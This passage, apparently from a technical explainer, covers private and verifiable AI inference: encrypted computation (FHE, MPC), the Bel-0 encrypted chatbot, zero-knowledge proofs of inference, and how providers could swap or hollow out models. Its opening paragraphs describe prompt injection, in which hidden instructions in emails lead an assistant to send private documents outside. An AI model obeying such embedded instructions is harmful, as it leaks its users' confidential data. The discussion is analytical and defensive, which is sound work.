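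To find a restaurant, the assistant has to use a search engine or another AI model outside the TEE. The easiest way to get a good answer is to send everything that might be relevant, perhaps thirty facts about the guests. The search company then learns private details from messages it could not read itself, even though the sealed server worked perfectly. If the same company designs the assistant and runs the search engine, it has a commercial reason to let the assistant share a lot.

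Strangers can also influence the assistant through the emails and messages it reads, which might contain hidden instructions to send private documents to an outside address. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send messages out the "lethal trifecta". A TEE keeps others from reading its memory, but it doesn't stop the assistant from sending messages the owner wouldn't approve of.

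Green's third concern is that governments could make AI assistants search people's messages for signs of a crime and report what they find. Britain can already order companies to change their systems, and in 2021 Apple itself proposed checking users' photos for child abuse material. Outsiders might learn from a public log that a company had installed new instructions, but the log wouldn't stop the company from using them.

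These objections apply to the firm if it lets an assistant search its documents and the web in the same session, but not to the patient's question if the model answers it without an outside service. The firm's assistant could send less, as PAPILLON's local model does, and ask only for a restaurant in a certain area with a table for six and dishes without Szechuan pepper. But a hidden instruction in an email might make it send more. OpenAI's lockdown mode for ChatGPT reduces the risk by restricting web searches, which would also make it harder for the assistant to find the restaurant.

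## Computing on a prompt that stays encrypted

Sealed hardware requires users to trust the chip maker. They don't have to with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), in which a server calculates on an encrypted prompt, or with multi-party computation (MPC), in which several servers each hold only part of the data. Both methods are far slower than running a model normally.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

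A language model turns a prompt into lists of numbers, and most of its work is multiplying them by weights and adding up the results. A server can do both while the numbers stay encrypted. Most recent systems use CKKS, an encryption scheme for approximate numbers. The following is a much simplified version.

The user's secret key is 7, and every result is the remainder after division by 1,000. To encrypt the number 3, the user's software multiplies it by 100, adds a little random noise, here 2, and picks a random number, here 123. It then calculates 302 − 123 × 7 = −559, which has a remainder of 441, and sends the pair (123, 441). To decrypt the pair, it calculates 123 × 7 + 441 = 1,302, which has a remainder of 302. Dividing by 100 gives 3.02, or about 3.

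The server can work with such pairs without the key:

- Adding: the user also encrypts 4 as (456, 207), with noise of −1. The server adds the two pairs and gets (579, 648), which decrypts to 701, or about 7.
- Multiplying by a weight of 2: the server doubles both numbers in (123, 441) and gets (246, 882), which decrypts to 604, or about 6.

Without the noise, anyone who knew that a pair encrypts 3 could solve for the key. For the same reason, the user's software shouldn't reveal an unrounded result. If the server learned that (579, 648) decrypts to exactly 701, it could work out that the key is 7.

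Real keys contain tens of thousands of numbers. In *Cachemir* (2026), a system for encrypted text generation, one encrypted pair holds up to 32,768 values, which the server processes together. According to Kun's *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026), the server doesn't get "even a single bit of information" about the inputs, outputs or anything in between unless someone breaks the encryption. HEIR is Google's tool for converting ordinary programs into ones that run on encrypted data. Its published examples are small models.

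### The refresh step

Multiplying two encrypted numbers is harder. In the example, 3 and 4 are stored as 300 and 400, and their product is 120,000, which is 12 scaled up by 100 twice. The server has to divide by 100 to restore the scale, and in CKKS this also shrinks the modulus (1,000 in the example). Real systems start with a modulus hundreds of digits long, and each multiplication uses up part of it. *Cachemir* allows 13 multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh the encrypted number.

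This refresh is called bootstrapping. The user gives the server an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server uses it to run the decryption calculation on encrypted data. The result is a new encryption of the same number that allows more multiplications. The server sees neither the key nor the number. In some other schemes, bootstrapping reduces the noise, but in CKKS it adds a small error. The designers therefore need enough precision for the answer to stay accurate through hundreds of refreshes.

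Bootstrapping is usually the slowest operation. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reports that a simple version of GPT-2 needed 11,751 bootstraps for each token it generated. Four improvements reduced this to 1,072 and cut the time from 4,715 seconds to 544. One was an encrypted cache of work on earlier tokens, so the server didn't have to process the whole text again for each new token.

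### Replacing softmax with polynomials

A model also needs operations other than addition and multiplication. Softmax, which determines how much each token influences another, uses exponentials and division. Common activation functions, which transform values between layers, use them too. Normalisation uses square roots. CKKS can't calculate any of these directly, so designers replace them with polynomials, which need only addition and multiplication.

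A simple polynomial for the exponential function is

*e<sup>x</sup>* ≈ 1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6.

At *x* = 1 it gives 2.67, close to the true value of 2.72. At *x* = 5 it gives 39, while the true value is 148. A polynomial is only accurate over a limited range, and a wider range needs a polynomial of higher degree. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built an encrypted version of Llama 3 called Themis, use the following bound. A polynomial of degree *d* is accurate enough if

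*d* ≥ *h* (*C*/*τ*)<sup>1/*s*</sup>,

where *h* is half the width of the range, *τ* is the largest acceptable error, and *C* and *s* depend on how smooth the function is. Doubling the range doubles the degree in this bound, and a higher degree means more multiplications and more refreshes.

Running a language model on an encrypted prompt takes a lot of computation because a few of the model's internal values are far larger than the rest. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) reduce these outliers in two ways. They rotate the lists of internal values, which can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), and adjust the weights so that the model still gives the same answer. They also put fixed tokens before the prompt, which keeps the values for later tokens smaller.

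An unusual prompt could still produce a value outside the range, where the polynomial may be badly wrong. Fan and colleagues choose their ranges using sample texts, then add safety margins because the samples can't cover every prompt.

### Bel-0

On 30 November 2026, Belfort released Bel-0, a public chatbot that runs entirely on encrypted data. It uses Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. De Poorter (2026), in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*, says Bel-0 starts answering within five seconds and then writes about two tokens a second. *Current limitations*, a chapter of Belfort's white paper, gives a more exact speed of 1.7 tokens a second, or 0.59 seconds per token.

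A prompt can have at most 128 tokens, roughly 95 words, and the prompt and answer together can have at most 513 tokens. Nora's question about her tablets would fit, but the firm's draft merger agreement wouldn't. Bel-0 also can't answer follow-up questions, because it doesn't keep the earlier exchange.

Nora shouldn't send her question, however. On its demo page, Belfort invites visitors to try a sensitive question but warns them not to submit real sensitive data. All users share one secret key, and the white paper includes the seed, the starting value used to generate that key. So anyone who obtains an encrypted prompt, including Belfort, can decrypt it.

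Belfort chose a shared key to save storage. For each secret key, the server needs about 45 gigabytes of evaluation keys, which let it multiply and refresh encrypted numbers but not decrypt them. A user with their own key would have to upload this data once, which takes an hour at 100 megabits a second. After that, a request with a streamed answer of 100 tokens uses only about 1.4 megabytes of traffic. Testers have already used Bel-0 with their own keys, and Belfort plans to give every user or organisation their own key.

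Belfort says the underlying model handles focused tasks well but falls far short of the leading models in reasoning and knowledge. Encryption can also change the answers, because a small error in a polynomial may make a different token score highest, which then affects every later token. Testers can check for this by running the same prompts through the ordinary Llama model, whose weights are public, and comparing the answers. They should turn off random sampling on both sides, since it would also make the answers differ.

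Bel-0's speed is better suited to sorting documents overnight than to conversation. It would take about seven seconds to give a short contract clause a five-token label, so the firm could label nearly 4,000 clauses in eight hours.

Bel-0 currently serves one request at a time, so a 100-token answer costs more than 50 cents if a B200 rents for $4 an hour. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800 tokens per dollar, or about $357 per million tokens. If a host sold the same model unencrypted for ten cents per million tokens, the encrypted version would cost about 3,600 times as much at that rate.

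### How much slower than ordinary inference

Earlier systems were much slower. GPUs made a large difference. *EncryptedLLM* reports running GPT-2 on encrypted data over 200 times faster on a GPU than on an ordinary processor. For larger models, Park and colleagues collected results from three research systems: NEXUS, MOAI and one by Jayashankar and colleagues. The table compares these with later systems. Every system in the table runs a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

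| System | Encrypted input | GPUs | Time to process the input | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS | 8 tokens | 4 A100s | 52 seconds per token, averaged over a batch | – |
| MOAI | 8 tokens | 1 A100 | 225 seconds | – |
| Jayashankar and colleagues | 128 tokens | 8 B200s | 134 seconds | – |
| Park and colleagues | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | 8 RTX 4090s | 85 seconds | 33 seconds |
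| Fan and colleagues | 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366 seconds | – |
| Bel-0 | Up to 128 tokens | 8 B200s | Up to 5 seconds | 0.59 seconds |

The fairest comparison for Bel-0 is Jayashankar and colleagues' system, because both use eight B200s. If Bel-0 needs five seconds for a full-length prompt, it is about 27 times faster, which fits De Poorter's claim that Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes.

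De Poorter says Bel-0 is still much slower than the same model without encryption, but gives no ratio. The ratio can be estimated from the speed of the GPU's memory. To generate a token for one user, an ordinary server has to read all the weights once, which is 16 gigabytes for 8 billion weights of two bytes each. A B200 can read about 8,000 gigabytes a second, so each token takes at least 2 milliseconds. Bel-0 takes 590 milliseconds, about 300 times as long, and uses eight GPUs instead of one, so it is roughly 2,400 times less efficient per GPU. The same calculation for Park and colleagues' system gives a ratio of about 19,000. Real servers don't reach the full memory speed, which would lower these ratios, but they usually process many users' requests together, which would raise them considerably.

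*TurboFHE* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Cerium, was slower on eight RTX 5090 GPUs than on four because the links between them couldn't move the encrypted data fast enough. TurboFHE estimates how long computation and data transfer would take under different ways of dividing the work, then picks one that suits the hardware. *ROSETTA* (2026) instead combines CKKS with a second encryption scheme, TFHE.

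Anyone comparing such systems should check four things:

1. Whether every layer runs on encrypted data. Abdennebi, Kara and Lahlou (2026), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption on Llama 3 model for privacy preserving LLM inference*, report up to 80 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, but their system secures only some of the layers.
2. Whether the whole prompt is encrypted. Park and colleagues send most of it in readable form, which would suit the firm if it put a public regulation first and a confidential clause at the end.
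3. Whether the time covers reading the prompt, writing one token or writing a whole answer.
4. Whether someone measured the time or only projected it. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* projects 26 minutes of refreshing per token for Llama-3-8B, or 9.5 hours without the cache.

### Splitting numbers between servers

MPC hides a number by splitting it into shares. Suppose the number is 30, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101. The user's software picks 77 at random and sends it to the first server. It sends 54 to the second server, because 77 + 54 = 131, which leaves a remainder of 30. Neither share reveals anything by itself. Given only the 77, the other share could be anything from 0 to 100, and so could the hidden number.

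To multiply the hidden number by a public weight of 3, each server multiplies its own share:

- First server: 77 × 3 = 231, which leaves 29.
- Second server: 54 × 3 = 162, which leaves 61.

The user adds 29 and 61 and gets 90, which is 30 × 3. The servers didn't have to exchange any messages.

The weights of a closed model are secret, so they need splitting too. Suppose the first server holds 40 as its share of the weight and the second holds 64, which together leave 3. The full product is

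(77 + 54) × (40 + 64) = 77 × 40 + 77 × 64 + 54 × 40 + 54 × 64.

The first server can calculate 77 × 40 and the second 54 × 64, but each of the other two products needs one number from each server. If the servers exchanged their shares, each could reconstruct the prompt and the weight.

They can avoid this with random numbers that someone has prepared and split between them in advance, for example 10, 20 and their product, 200, which leaves 99. The servers combine their shares to reveal only two differences: 30 − 10 = 20, and 3 − 20 = −17, which leaves 84. The random numbers disguise the prompt and the weight, so these differences are safe to reveal. The product then follows from

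99 + 20 × 20 + 84 × 10 + 20 × 84 = 3,019,

which leaves 90. Each server calculates its share of this sum, so neither sees the 90. The servers can process a whole matrix of weights in one exchange, but they need new random numbers for each multiplication.

Softmax and activation functions take many more exchanges. To find out whether a hidden number is negative, for instance, the servers have to work through its binary digits without revealing them. The layers also have to run one after another, so if each of 32 layers took 30 rounds of messages, a token would need 960 rounds. That would add about 0.2 seconds between machines in the same data centre, at 0.2 milliseconds per round, and 96 seconds between continents, at 100 milliseconds per round.

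Fan and colleagues name this back-and-forth and the amount of data as the main overheads of MPC. PUMA, one of the systems they cite, took about five minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in 2023.

MPC also fails if the servers combine their shares, so independent organisations should run them. This slows the computation unless the organisations put their machines in the same building. Some systems avoid the need for a second company by making the user's computer one of the two parties. The user then doesn't have to trust anyone not to collude, but their computer must stay connected and exchange large amounts of data throughout the computation.

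### Cheaper schemes and an attack on them

Because the non-linear steps are so slow, some researchers have tried revealing the hidden values to a server in scrambled order. An activation function treats each value separately, so the order doesn't matter. The user's side might shuffle (2, −1, 5) into (5, 2, −1), let the server apply the function at full speed, and put the results back in order. A real list has thousands of values, and trying every order would take longer than the age of the universe.

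But an attacker doesn't have to find the order. Ritual's *Cryptography*, a list of the company's research, includes *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, a paper from May 2025 by Pal, Choi and colleagues. Their attack recovers prompts from shuffled values. An attacker who has the model's weights can do this one token at a time:

1. Run the model on every possible first token, about 128,000 for Llama 3.
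2. Sort the values that each token produces, and sort the shuffled values as well.
3. Choose the token whose sorted values match. Both (2, −1, 5) and (5, 2, −1) become (−1, 2, 5), so the shuffling makes no difference.
4. Keep that token and repeat the process for the next one.

Guessing a 100-token prompt takes at most 12.8 million attempts instead of an astronomical number. The provider of a closed model always has the weights, so shuffling wouldn't protect users from the provider.

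Researchers at Ritual also proposed an alternative called Cascade in July 2025. It divides the tokens among several servers so that none of them has the values for the whole prompt. This makes it harder to guess the prompt one token at a time. A server that lacks the values for the preceding token has to guess both tokens together, from about 16 billion combinations. Each further missing token multiplies that number by 128,000. However, ordinary language is predictable, so another language model could suggest likely words to try first. Cascade doesn't offer the mathematical guarantee of FHE or full MPC, and it fails if the servers combine their values.

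*Encrypted Large Model Inference* (2025) proposes a different method, equivariant encryption, which transforms the hidden values so that the model can work on them directly, and claims almost no loss of speed. For the model to work, the transformation has to preserve much of the data's structure, which an attacker may be able to exploit. The failure of the shuffling schemes is a good reason not to trust this method with the firm's documents until independent researchers have tried to break it.

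### What a closed provider would have to do

FHE lets a provider keep its weights on its own servers, but the provider has to run a modified model that replaces softmax and the other non-linear functions with polynomials. The provider would have to make this model and check that it still behaves like the original, because an outside company can't do this without the weights.

The provider would also have to protect its weights from users, which current systems often don't attempt. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public. In their system, the user's computer looks up the list of numbers for each token, then encrypts those numbers. For Llama-3-8B, the lookup table contains about half a billion of the model's 8 billion weights, and a closed provider probably wouldn't want to hand it out. Letting the user's computer do the non-linear steps would avoid the polynomials but reveal even more.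 A user who sends 30 and gets back 90 knows the weight is 3, and with enough results from a whole layer can work out its weights in the same way.

With MPC between servers, the provider would have to give shares of its weights to at least one independent organisation. If the servers colluded, they could reconstruct the user's prompt and the model. An AI company might be reluctant to take that risk with its most valuable property.

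No provider appears to offer a leading closed model through FHE or MPC. All the language models described here are open, so the firm could run one on its own computers without encryption. Llama 3.1 8B needs only about 16 gigabytes of memory. Encrypted computing would be more useful with a closed model, or with an open one too large for the firm's hardware. Belfort is aiming for models of 27 and 70 billion parameters with Bel-1 and Bel-2. Bel-1 is due in 2027, and Belfort hopes that by 2029 dedicated hardware will make encrypted AI cheaper than running a model in-house.

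### What the server can still see

Encryption doesn't hide the time of a request, its size or the user's network address. Fan and colleagues' system also reveals to the server how many tokens are in the prompt and how long the model runs. The patient therefore still needs a proxy and anonymous payment to hide that they are using the service.

Evaluation keys also create a problem for anonymity. The server must use the matching set of keys for each request, so it can link all the requests made with the same set, even if they arrive through a proxy and each comes with a fresh blind-signed token. Changing keys for every session would prevent this, but with a system like Bel-0 the user would have to upload another 45 gigabytes each time. MPC that relies only on split numbers doesn't have this problem, because the user's software splits each prompt afresh.

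The user also has to trust the software that encrypts the prompt, since it sees the text and holds the key. One simple check is to encrypt the same prompt twice. The results should differ, because the software should choose new random numbers each time. If they are identical, the server can recognise repeated prompts and may be able to test guesses about their contents. Encryption hides the evaluator's test questions but doesn't prove which model answered them. Belfort acknowledges that its server could run a different model and still return a validly encrypted answer.

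## Proving which model produced the answer

Some relays swap in cheaper models, which is rarely detectable from a single answer. The provider could also cheat to save money. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways, such as running a compressed copy of the advertised model, shortening its hidden reasoning or reusing a stored answer to a similar question.

The cryptographic remedy is for the provider to commit to its weights and send a zero-knowledge proof with each answer.

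### What the proof covers

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement:

- Everyone knows the model's architecture, meaning the number, type and size of its layers, and the commitment to its weights.
- The user and the provider know the prompt and the answer.
- Only the provider knows the weights and the activations, the intermediate values that the model calculates on the way to an answer.

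The user's software accepts the proof if some set of weights matches the commitment and, when used in that architecture, produces the answer from the prompt. Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the provider also has to fix the random seed.

The provider still reads the prompt, because it runs the model and makes the proof. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026; not the Wang whose scheme appeared earlier) can hide the prompt from an outside auditor but not from the provider. Such a proof gives the firm no secrecy, and the patient still needs a proxy and anonymous payment.

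As with public keys, users should get the commitment from a public source, not from the relay, and check that everyone gets the same one. Otherwise the provider could keep a separate model for the evaluator. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) calls a similar trick "fairwashing", where a provider runs a biased model for users and an unbiased one during an audit.

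### Checking a matrix product

Most of a model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Checking a product takes far less work than calculating it. Suppose matrix *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). A server returns *C*, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), as their product.

The user picks a random list of numbers, *r* = (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it:

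- *B* times *r* is (5 × 1 + 6 × 2, 7 × 1 + 8 × 2) = (17, 23). *A* times that is (17 + 2 × 23, 3 × 17 + 4 × 23) = (63, 143).
- *C* times *r* is (19 + 22 × 2, 43 + 50 × 2) = (63, 143).

The results match. If the server had changed the 22 to 23, the second calculation would have given (65, 143), and the user would have caught the error.

A server that knew *r* beforehand could cheat, for example by changing the top row of *C* to (21, 21), which would still give 63. The user must therefore choose *r* after the server has fixed *C*. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime *p*, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1 in *p*.

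For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes about 69 billion multiplications of single numbers. The check takes about 50 million.

Wang's 2025 scheme for the DeepSeek model reduces the check further, to one equation. It uses powers of a single random number *z*, here 2. On one side, the two results combine into 63 + 143 × 2² = 635. On the other, the columns of *A* combine into 1 + 3 × 2² = 13 and 2 + 4 × 2² = 18, and the rows of *B* into 17 and 23, as before. Then 13 × 17 + 18 × 23 is also 635. A wrong product would satisfy this equation for only a few values of *z*, so choosing *z* at random from a huge range almost always exposes the error.

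### Sumcheck

The user can't do this calculation for a closed model, because *B* contains the secret weights. Sumcheck is a protocol that lets the server prove a sum without the user calculating each term. To prove that 13 × 17 + 18 × 23 = 635, they go through these steps:

1. The server draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line 13 + 5*t* gives 13 at *t* = 0 and 18 at *t* = 1, and the line 17 + 6*t* gives 17 and 23.
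2. It multiplies the two lines and sends the user the result, *g*(*t*) = 221 + 163*t* + 30*t*².
3. The user checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 221 + 414 = 635.
4. The user picks a random value, say *t* = 3, and calculates *g*(3) = 980.
5. The server proves that the lines have the values 28 and 35 at *t* = 3. The user checks that 28 × 35 = 980.

If the server had claimed a sum of 636, it would have had to send a different *g* to pass step 3. Two different curves of this kind agree at no more than two values of *t*, so the last step would almost certainly fail.

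Each round halves the length of the lists, so lists of 4,096 numbers take 12 rounds. At the end, the user needs only one value derived from the weights and one from the layer's input. The server proves the first value against its commitment, which is of a type that allows this without revealing the weights. In some systems, the second value becomes a claim about the previous layer's output, which the server proves next. The proof then starts at the answer and works back to the prompt.

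The numbers in *g* could reveal something about the weights, so zero-knowledge versions add random masks to them.

### Lookup tables

For softmax and activation functions, many proof systems use a public table of inputs and outputs instead of the polynomials common in encrypted computing. The server proves that every input-output pair it used is in the table.

The server can prove many lookups at once by adding fractions. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the server used 4, 4 and 1. The user picks a random number, here 10, and the server adds up 1 ÷ (10 − value) for the values it used, which gives 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/9 = 4/9. It also counts how often it used each table entry and calculates the same sum from the counts, 2 × 1/6 + 1 × 1/9 = 4/9. If it had used 5, which isn't in the table, the two sums would differ for almost every random number. Real systems first use another random number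 to combine each input and output into one value.

Proof systems work with whole numbers, while models normally use floating-point numbers, which are like decimals with a movable point. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits under ZK-LLM*, compared proofs using each type of number for the main matrix multiplications in one layer of Qwen2.5-14B, with a single input token. The whole-number proofs took 95 seconds, and the researchers estimate that floating-point proofs would take almost 34 hours.

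However, converting a model to whole numbers can ruin it. In Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs to one normalisation step ranged from 0 to about 65,461. The entries in a 65,536-entry table were therefore about 1 apart, and 66% of the inputs were rounded to zero. With tables of this size throughout, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about 1,500-fold. Using tables with 16.8 million entries for this type of step alone returned perplexity to its original level. GPT-2 had worked well with the small tables, so a method's success on GPT-2 doesn't show that it will work on larger models.

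Song also points out that if the provider serves the floating-point model but proves the whole-number version, the two may choose different tokens. If they do, even an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave.

### Replacing the user's random choices

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the user's random numbers with hashes. In the matrix example, the server would calculate *r* by hashing its commitment, the prompt, the answer and *C*. The server can't pick a false *C* to suit a known *r*, because changing *C* also changes *r*.

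However, the server can keep trying, getting a new *r* each time by changing something unimportant, such as a random number inside a commitment. If a false proof had a one-in-a-million chance of passing, about a million attempts would probably be enough to find one that passes. Designers therefore use numbers so large that even 2<sup>64</sup> attempts are very unlikely to succeed.

### Measured costs

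The table gives measurements for whole models. A dash means that the papers cited here don't give the figure.

| System and model | Tokens | Hardware | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, Llama-2-7B | – | 1 RTX 3090 GPU | 388 seconds | 2.36 seconds | 183 kB |
| zkGPT, GPT-2 | – | Processor, 32 threads | 21.8 seconds | – | 101 kB |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 Small | 16 | Processor, 32 threads | 104 seconds | – | – |
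| DeepProve, GPT-2 Medium | 16 | Processor, 32 threads | 222 seconds | – | – |
| DeepProve, GPT-2 Large | 16 | Processor, 32 threads | 526 seconds | – | – |
| FlashProve-Next, first version, Qwen3-0.6B | 152 | 1 RTX 4070 Ti SUPER GPU | 3,878 seconds | 12.0 seconds | 150 MB |
| FlashProve-Next, newer version, Qwen3-0.6B | – | 1 RTX 6000D GPU | 570 seconds | 10.8 seconds | 8.4 MB |

Anchuri and colleagues reran zkLLM for their March 2026 paper but used the proof size reported by zkLLM's developers. The zkGPT figures also come from that system's developers, as cited by Wang. Yoon and colleagues measured DeepProve in September 2026. The two FlashProve-Next rows aren't directly comparable with the others, because that system proves only a random sample of the computation.

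Proving time grows with prompt length, but less than proportionally. With GPT-2 Small, proving took 73 seconds for a 4-token prompt and 126 seconds for a 32-token prompt. Nora's question about her tablets is longer than 32 tokens, and these proofs cover only processing the prompt, not generating an answer.

Yoon and colleagues couldn't prove their largest models from start to finish because the proof needs too much memory. Other systems can prove much larger models. Song reports that FlashProve, a separate system despite its name, can prove a model with 400 billion parameters. Proving takes about 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary server takes to read the prompt.

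At such ratios, proving every answer is impractical. Song's newer version takes about 103 times as long to prove an answer as to generate it, so proving just 1% of answers would roughly double the provider's computing. But a random sample can be enough for the evaluator. Suppose it asks 2,000 questions and then requests proofs for 20 answers chosen at random. If the provider used a cheaper model for 10% of the answers, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of those.

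The provider must commit to its record of each answer before it learns which answers the evaluator will pick. It must also keep the prompts until then, which conflicts with zero data retention unless the evaluator resends the chosen prompts.

### Partial tests and projections

Other published times are much shorter than those in the table, or are for larger models, because they cover only part of the work or are projections.

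| Published figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 94 seconds, NanoZK | One measured layer with a width of 128, on a processor. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with a width of 768. |
| 14 minutes for GPT-2 Small, NanoZK | A projection for proving the layers one after another on a GPU |
| 2 minutes for GPT-2 Small, NanoZK | A projection for 12 GPUs working at once |
| 273 seconds for Qwen3-4B, FlashProve-Next | A development run with 6 random checks instead of the usual 153 |
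| 1.49 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model, FlashProve-Next | 64 small pieces of matrix multiplication, with their weights made public and no link to the served answer |
| 10.1 milliseconds to check a proof, FlashProve-Next | A reference circuit with 64 rows |

### Proving a random sample

FlashProve-Next (Song, November 2026) lets the provider keep its floating-point model. The server records intermediate values while it answers, and the provider then commits to the record and proves randomly chosen pieces of it. Each check starts from that piece's recorded inputs and allows for the rounding error of a single step, so errors don't build up from layer to layer.

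The number of checks depends on how much cheating they should catch. If half the computation is wrong, each random check has a 1 in 2 chance of missing it, so the chance that *k* checks all miss it is 1 in 2<sup>*k*</sup>. Song assumes that a cheating provider might try 2<sup>64</sup> times to get lucky hashes, and wants the provider's total chance of success to stay below 1 in 2<sup>40</sup>. Half of that allowance is reserved for other sources of error, which adds one check and brings the total to 64 + 40 + 1 = 105.

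The system makes 315 checks, 105 each for reading the input, calculating the answer and choosing the tokens. The newer version can use a random number that the user reveals only after the provider has committed. This gives the provider fewer chances to try again, and Song accepts a higher risk of 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, so 153 checks are enough.

These settings may not catch a provider that cheats on slightly less than half the computation. Lowering the threshold to 10% would take 2,073 checks and make proving about 6.6 times as much work. However, common ways of cheating affect far more than half. When Song ran a different model or compressed the weights to 4 bits, all the computation counted as wrong. In a separate test, the software accepted the one honest proof and rejected all 13 manipulated ones, although these proofs used only 12 checks each.

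Long documents are harder to check because the model gives many earlier words so little attention that ignoring them changes the result less than rounding does. With about 32,000 tokens, a cheater could skip at most 52–55% of Qwen3-4B's computation without exceeding the permitted error. Recording one more value for each step lowers this limit to 33–37%. Reaching either limit would require knowing beforehand which words don't matter.

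Song also hasn't yet proved that the faster version is zero-knowledge. If rounding errors cause a proof to fail, the failure could leak information, because those errors depend on hidden values.

### Hollow models

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produced the answer, but the provider chose those weights. Gong and colleagues describe two ways to make a small model look like a large one.

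The first adds empty layers. Each part of a layer in a typical language model calculates something from its input and adds the result to that input. If its weights are all zero, it adds nothing. A provider with a 32-layer model could announce 80 layers, fill the other 48 with zeros and commit to all 80. It would run only the 32 real layers to answer users. If someone asked for a proof, it could fill in the values for the empty layers by copying.

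The second makes the model wider by repeating its values. Suppose a small model passes the values (2, 5) to a normalisation step, which subtracts the average, 3.5, and divides by the standard deviation, 1.5, to give (−1, 1). A model twice as wide could pass (2, 5, 2, 5). The average and standard deviation stay the same, so the result is (−1, 1, −1, 1). The provider sets the other weights so that the copies don't mix until the end, where the model averages them and gives the same answer as the small model.

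The proof system works as designed in both cases, since the announced architecture with the committed weights does produce that answer. Nobody can tell a hollow model from a normal one by looking at the proofs. The attack doesn't apply when the weights are public or the commitment matches a trusted reference. Gong and colleagues didn't test whether comparing a hollow model's answers with other models' answers would expose it.

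A dishonest provider could also commit to a small model and sell it under a large one's name. FlashProve-Next hides the architecture, so its users wouldn't know how many layers the provider claims to run.

Someone therefore has to connect the commitment to the advertised model. An auditor with access to the weights could recalculate the commitment and sign it. Evaluators could also publish test results for a particular commitment, and users could check that their answers come from the tested model. Those results would probably satisfy the patient, who cares about the quality of the answer, but not a customer who pays according to model size or a regulator whose rules depend on it.

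### Cheaper alternatives

| Method | What the provider must do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Spot checks of activations | Commit to intermediate values and reveal some of them | Reveals weights and may miss subtle cheating |
| Statistical tests | Nothing | No evidence about any single answer |
| Web-session proofs | Nothing | Identify the server, not the weights |
| Attestation from sealed hardware | Run the model in a TEE and include the weights in the measurement | Users have to trust the chip maker |

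Sealed hardware slows the model far less than a zero-knowledge proof does. Song cites a 2.9% loss of speed on an H100 GPU handling 64 simultaneous requests, and a 15.4% loss with a single request.

### Spot checks of activations

Anchuri and colleagues check a single random path through the model:

1. The provider answers the prompt, puts all the activations in a Merkle tree and sends the user the root.
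2. The user picks one output value at random.
3. The provider reveals that value, all the values that fed into it and the weights that connect them. It proves that they match its commitments.
4. The user recalculates the output value.
5. The user picks one of the inputs at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until the path reaches the prompt.

The path has to cover every layer because the differences between two similar models appear mainly in the later ones. A single check in an early layer would often miss them.

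A zkLLM proof took 388 seconds to make. On the same machine, committing to Llama-2-7B's activations took 5.8 milliseconds and checking a path took 12.4 milliseconds, but this method's proofs are larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 megabytes each.

This method isn't zero-knowledge, because about half of each proof consists of weights and the data needed to check them. Llama-2-7B's weights take up about 14 gigabytes, so someone who collected around 10,000 proofs on different paths could have most of the model. The method is therefore a poor fit for a closed model unless the provider trusts the auditor. Anchuri and colleagues suggest adding zero-knowledge, which would make the proofs slower.

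The method is best at catching a provider that runs a different model and honestly records what that model did. In tests, every comparison between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B showed a measurable difference. The tests also included activations forged to pass, and the forgery was detectable on all 3.5 million paths examined. A lightly compressed copy of the same model might be harder to recognise.

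If a provider changes only one value in a layer with 4,096 values, one path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of catching the change. The user would need about 2,800 paths for a 50% chance of catching it. The researchers haven't solved the general case, in which a cheating provider can choose any answer from a language model and any set of false activations.

Another proposal is to have two servers run the same model. If the servers disagree, a referee repeatedly halves the section of the computation it is searching until it finds the first step where they differ, then recalculates that step. Searching a million steps would take about 20 rounds. The method requires at least one server to be honest, and the provider would have to give its weights to an independent company.

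### Statistical tests

A tester can compare many answers from a suspect service with answers from a trusted source. Suppose the official model answers a certain question with "seven" 60% of the time, and a cheaper model does so 40% of the time. If the service is running the cheaper model, 100 answers from each source should show a gap of about 20 percentage points. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about 7 points, so a 20-point gap is fairly strong evidence that the service isn't running the official model.

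If the service uses the cheaper model for only 20% of queries, the expected gap falls to 4 points. The tester would then need 25 times as many answers, or 2,500 from each source, to be just as sure. Song reports that one such method, model equality testing, fails when the provider substitutes another model for 20% of queries or fewer.

Testers need a trusted source to compare a model's answers with. They can compare a relay with the official API, but they usually have nothing independent to compare the official API with. They can still ask the same questions repeatedly over several months to see whether the model has changed. Anonymous queries make these tests more reliable because the service can't recognise the tester.

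Someone with a model's weights can check whether the model produced a particular answer. In a method called TOPLOC, the provider attaches 258 bytes of data about the model's internal values for every 32 tokens. The checker runs the model once over the prompt and answer and compares the values. Another method, DiFR, can reuse the random seed that chose the tokens. According to Song, it distinguished a model from its 4-bit version with an AUC above 0.999. Ordinary users of a closed model don't have the weights, but an auditor inside the company could use these methods.

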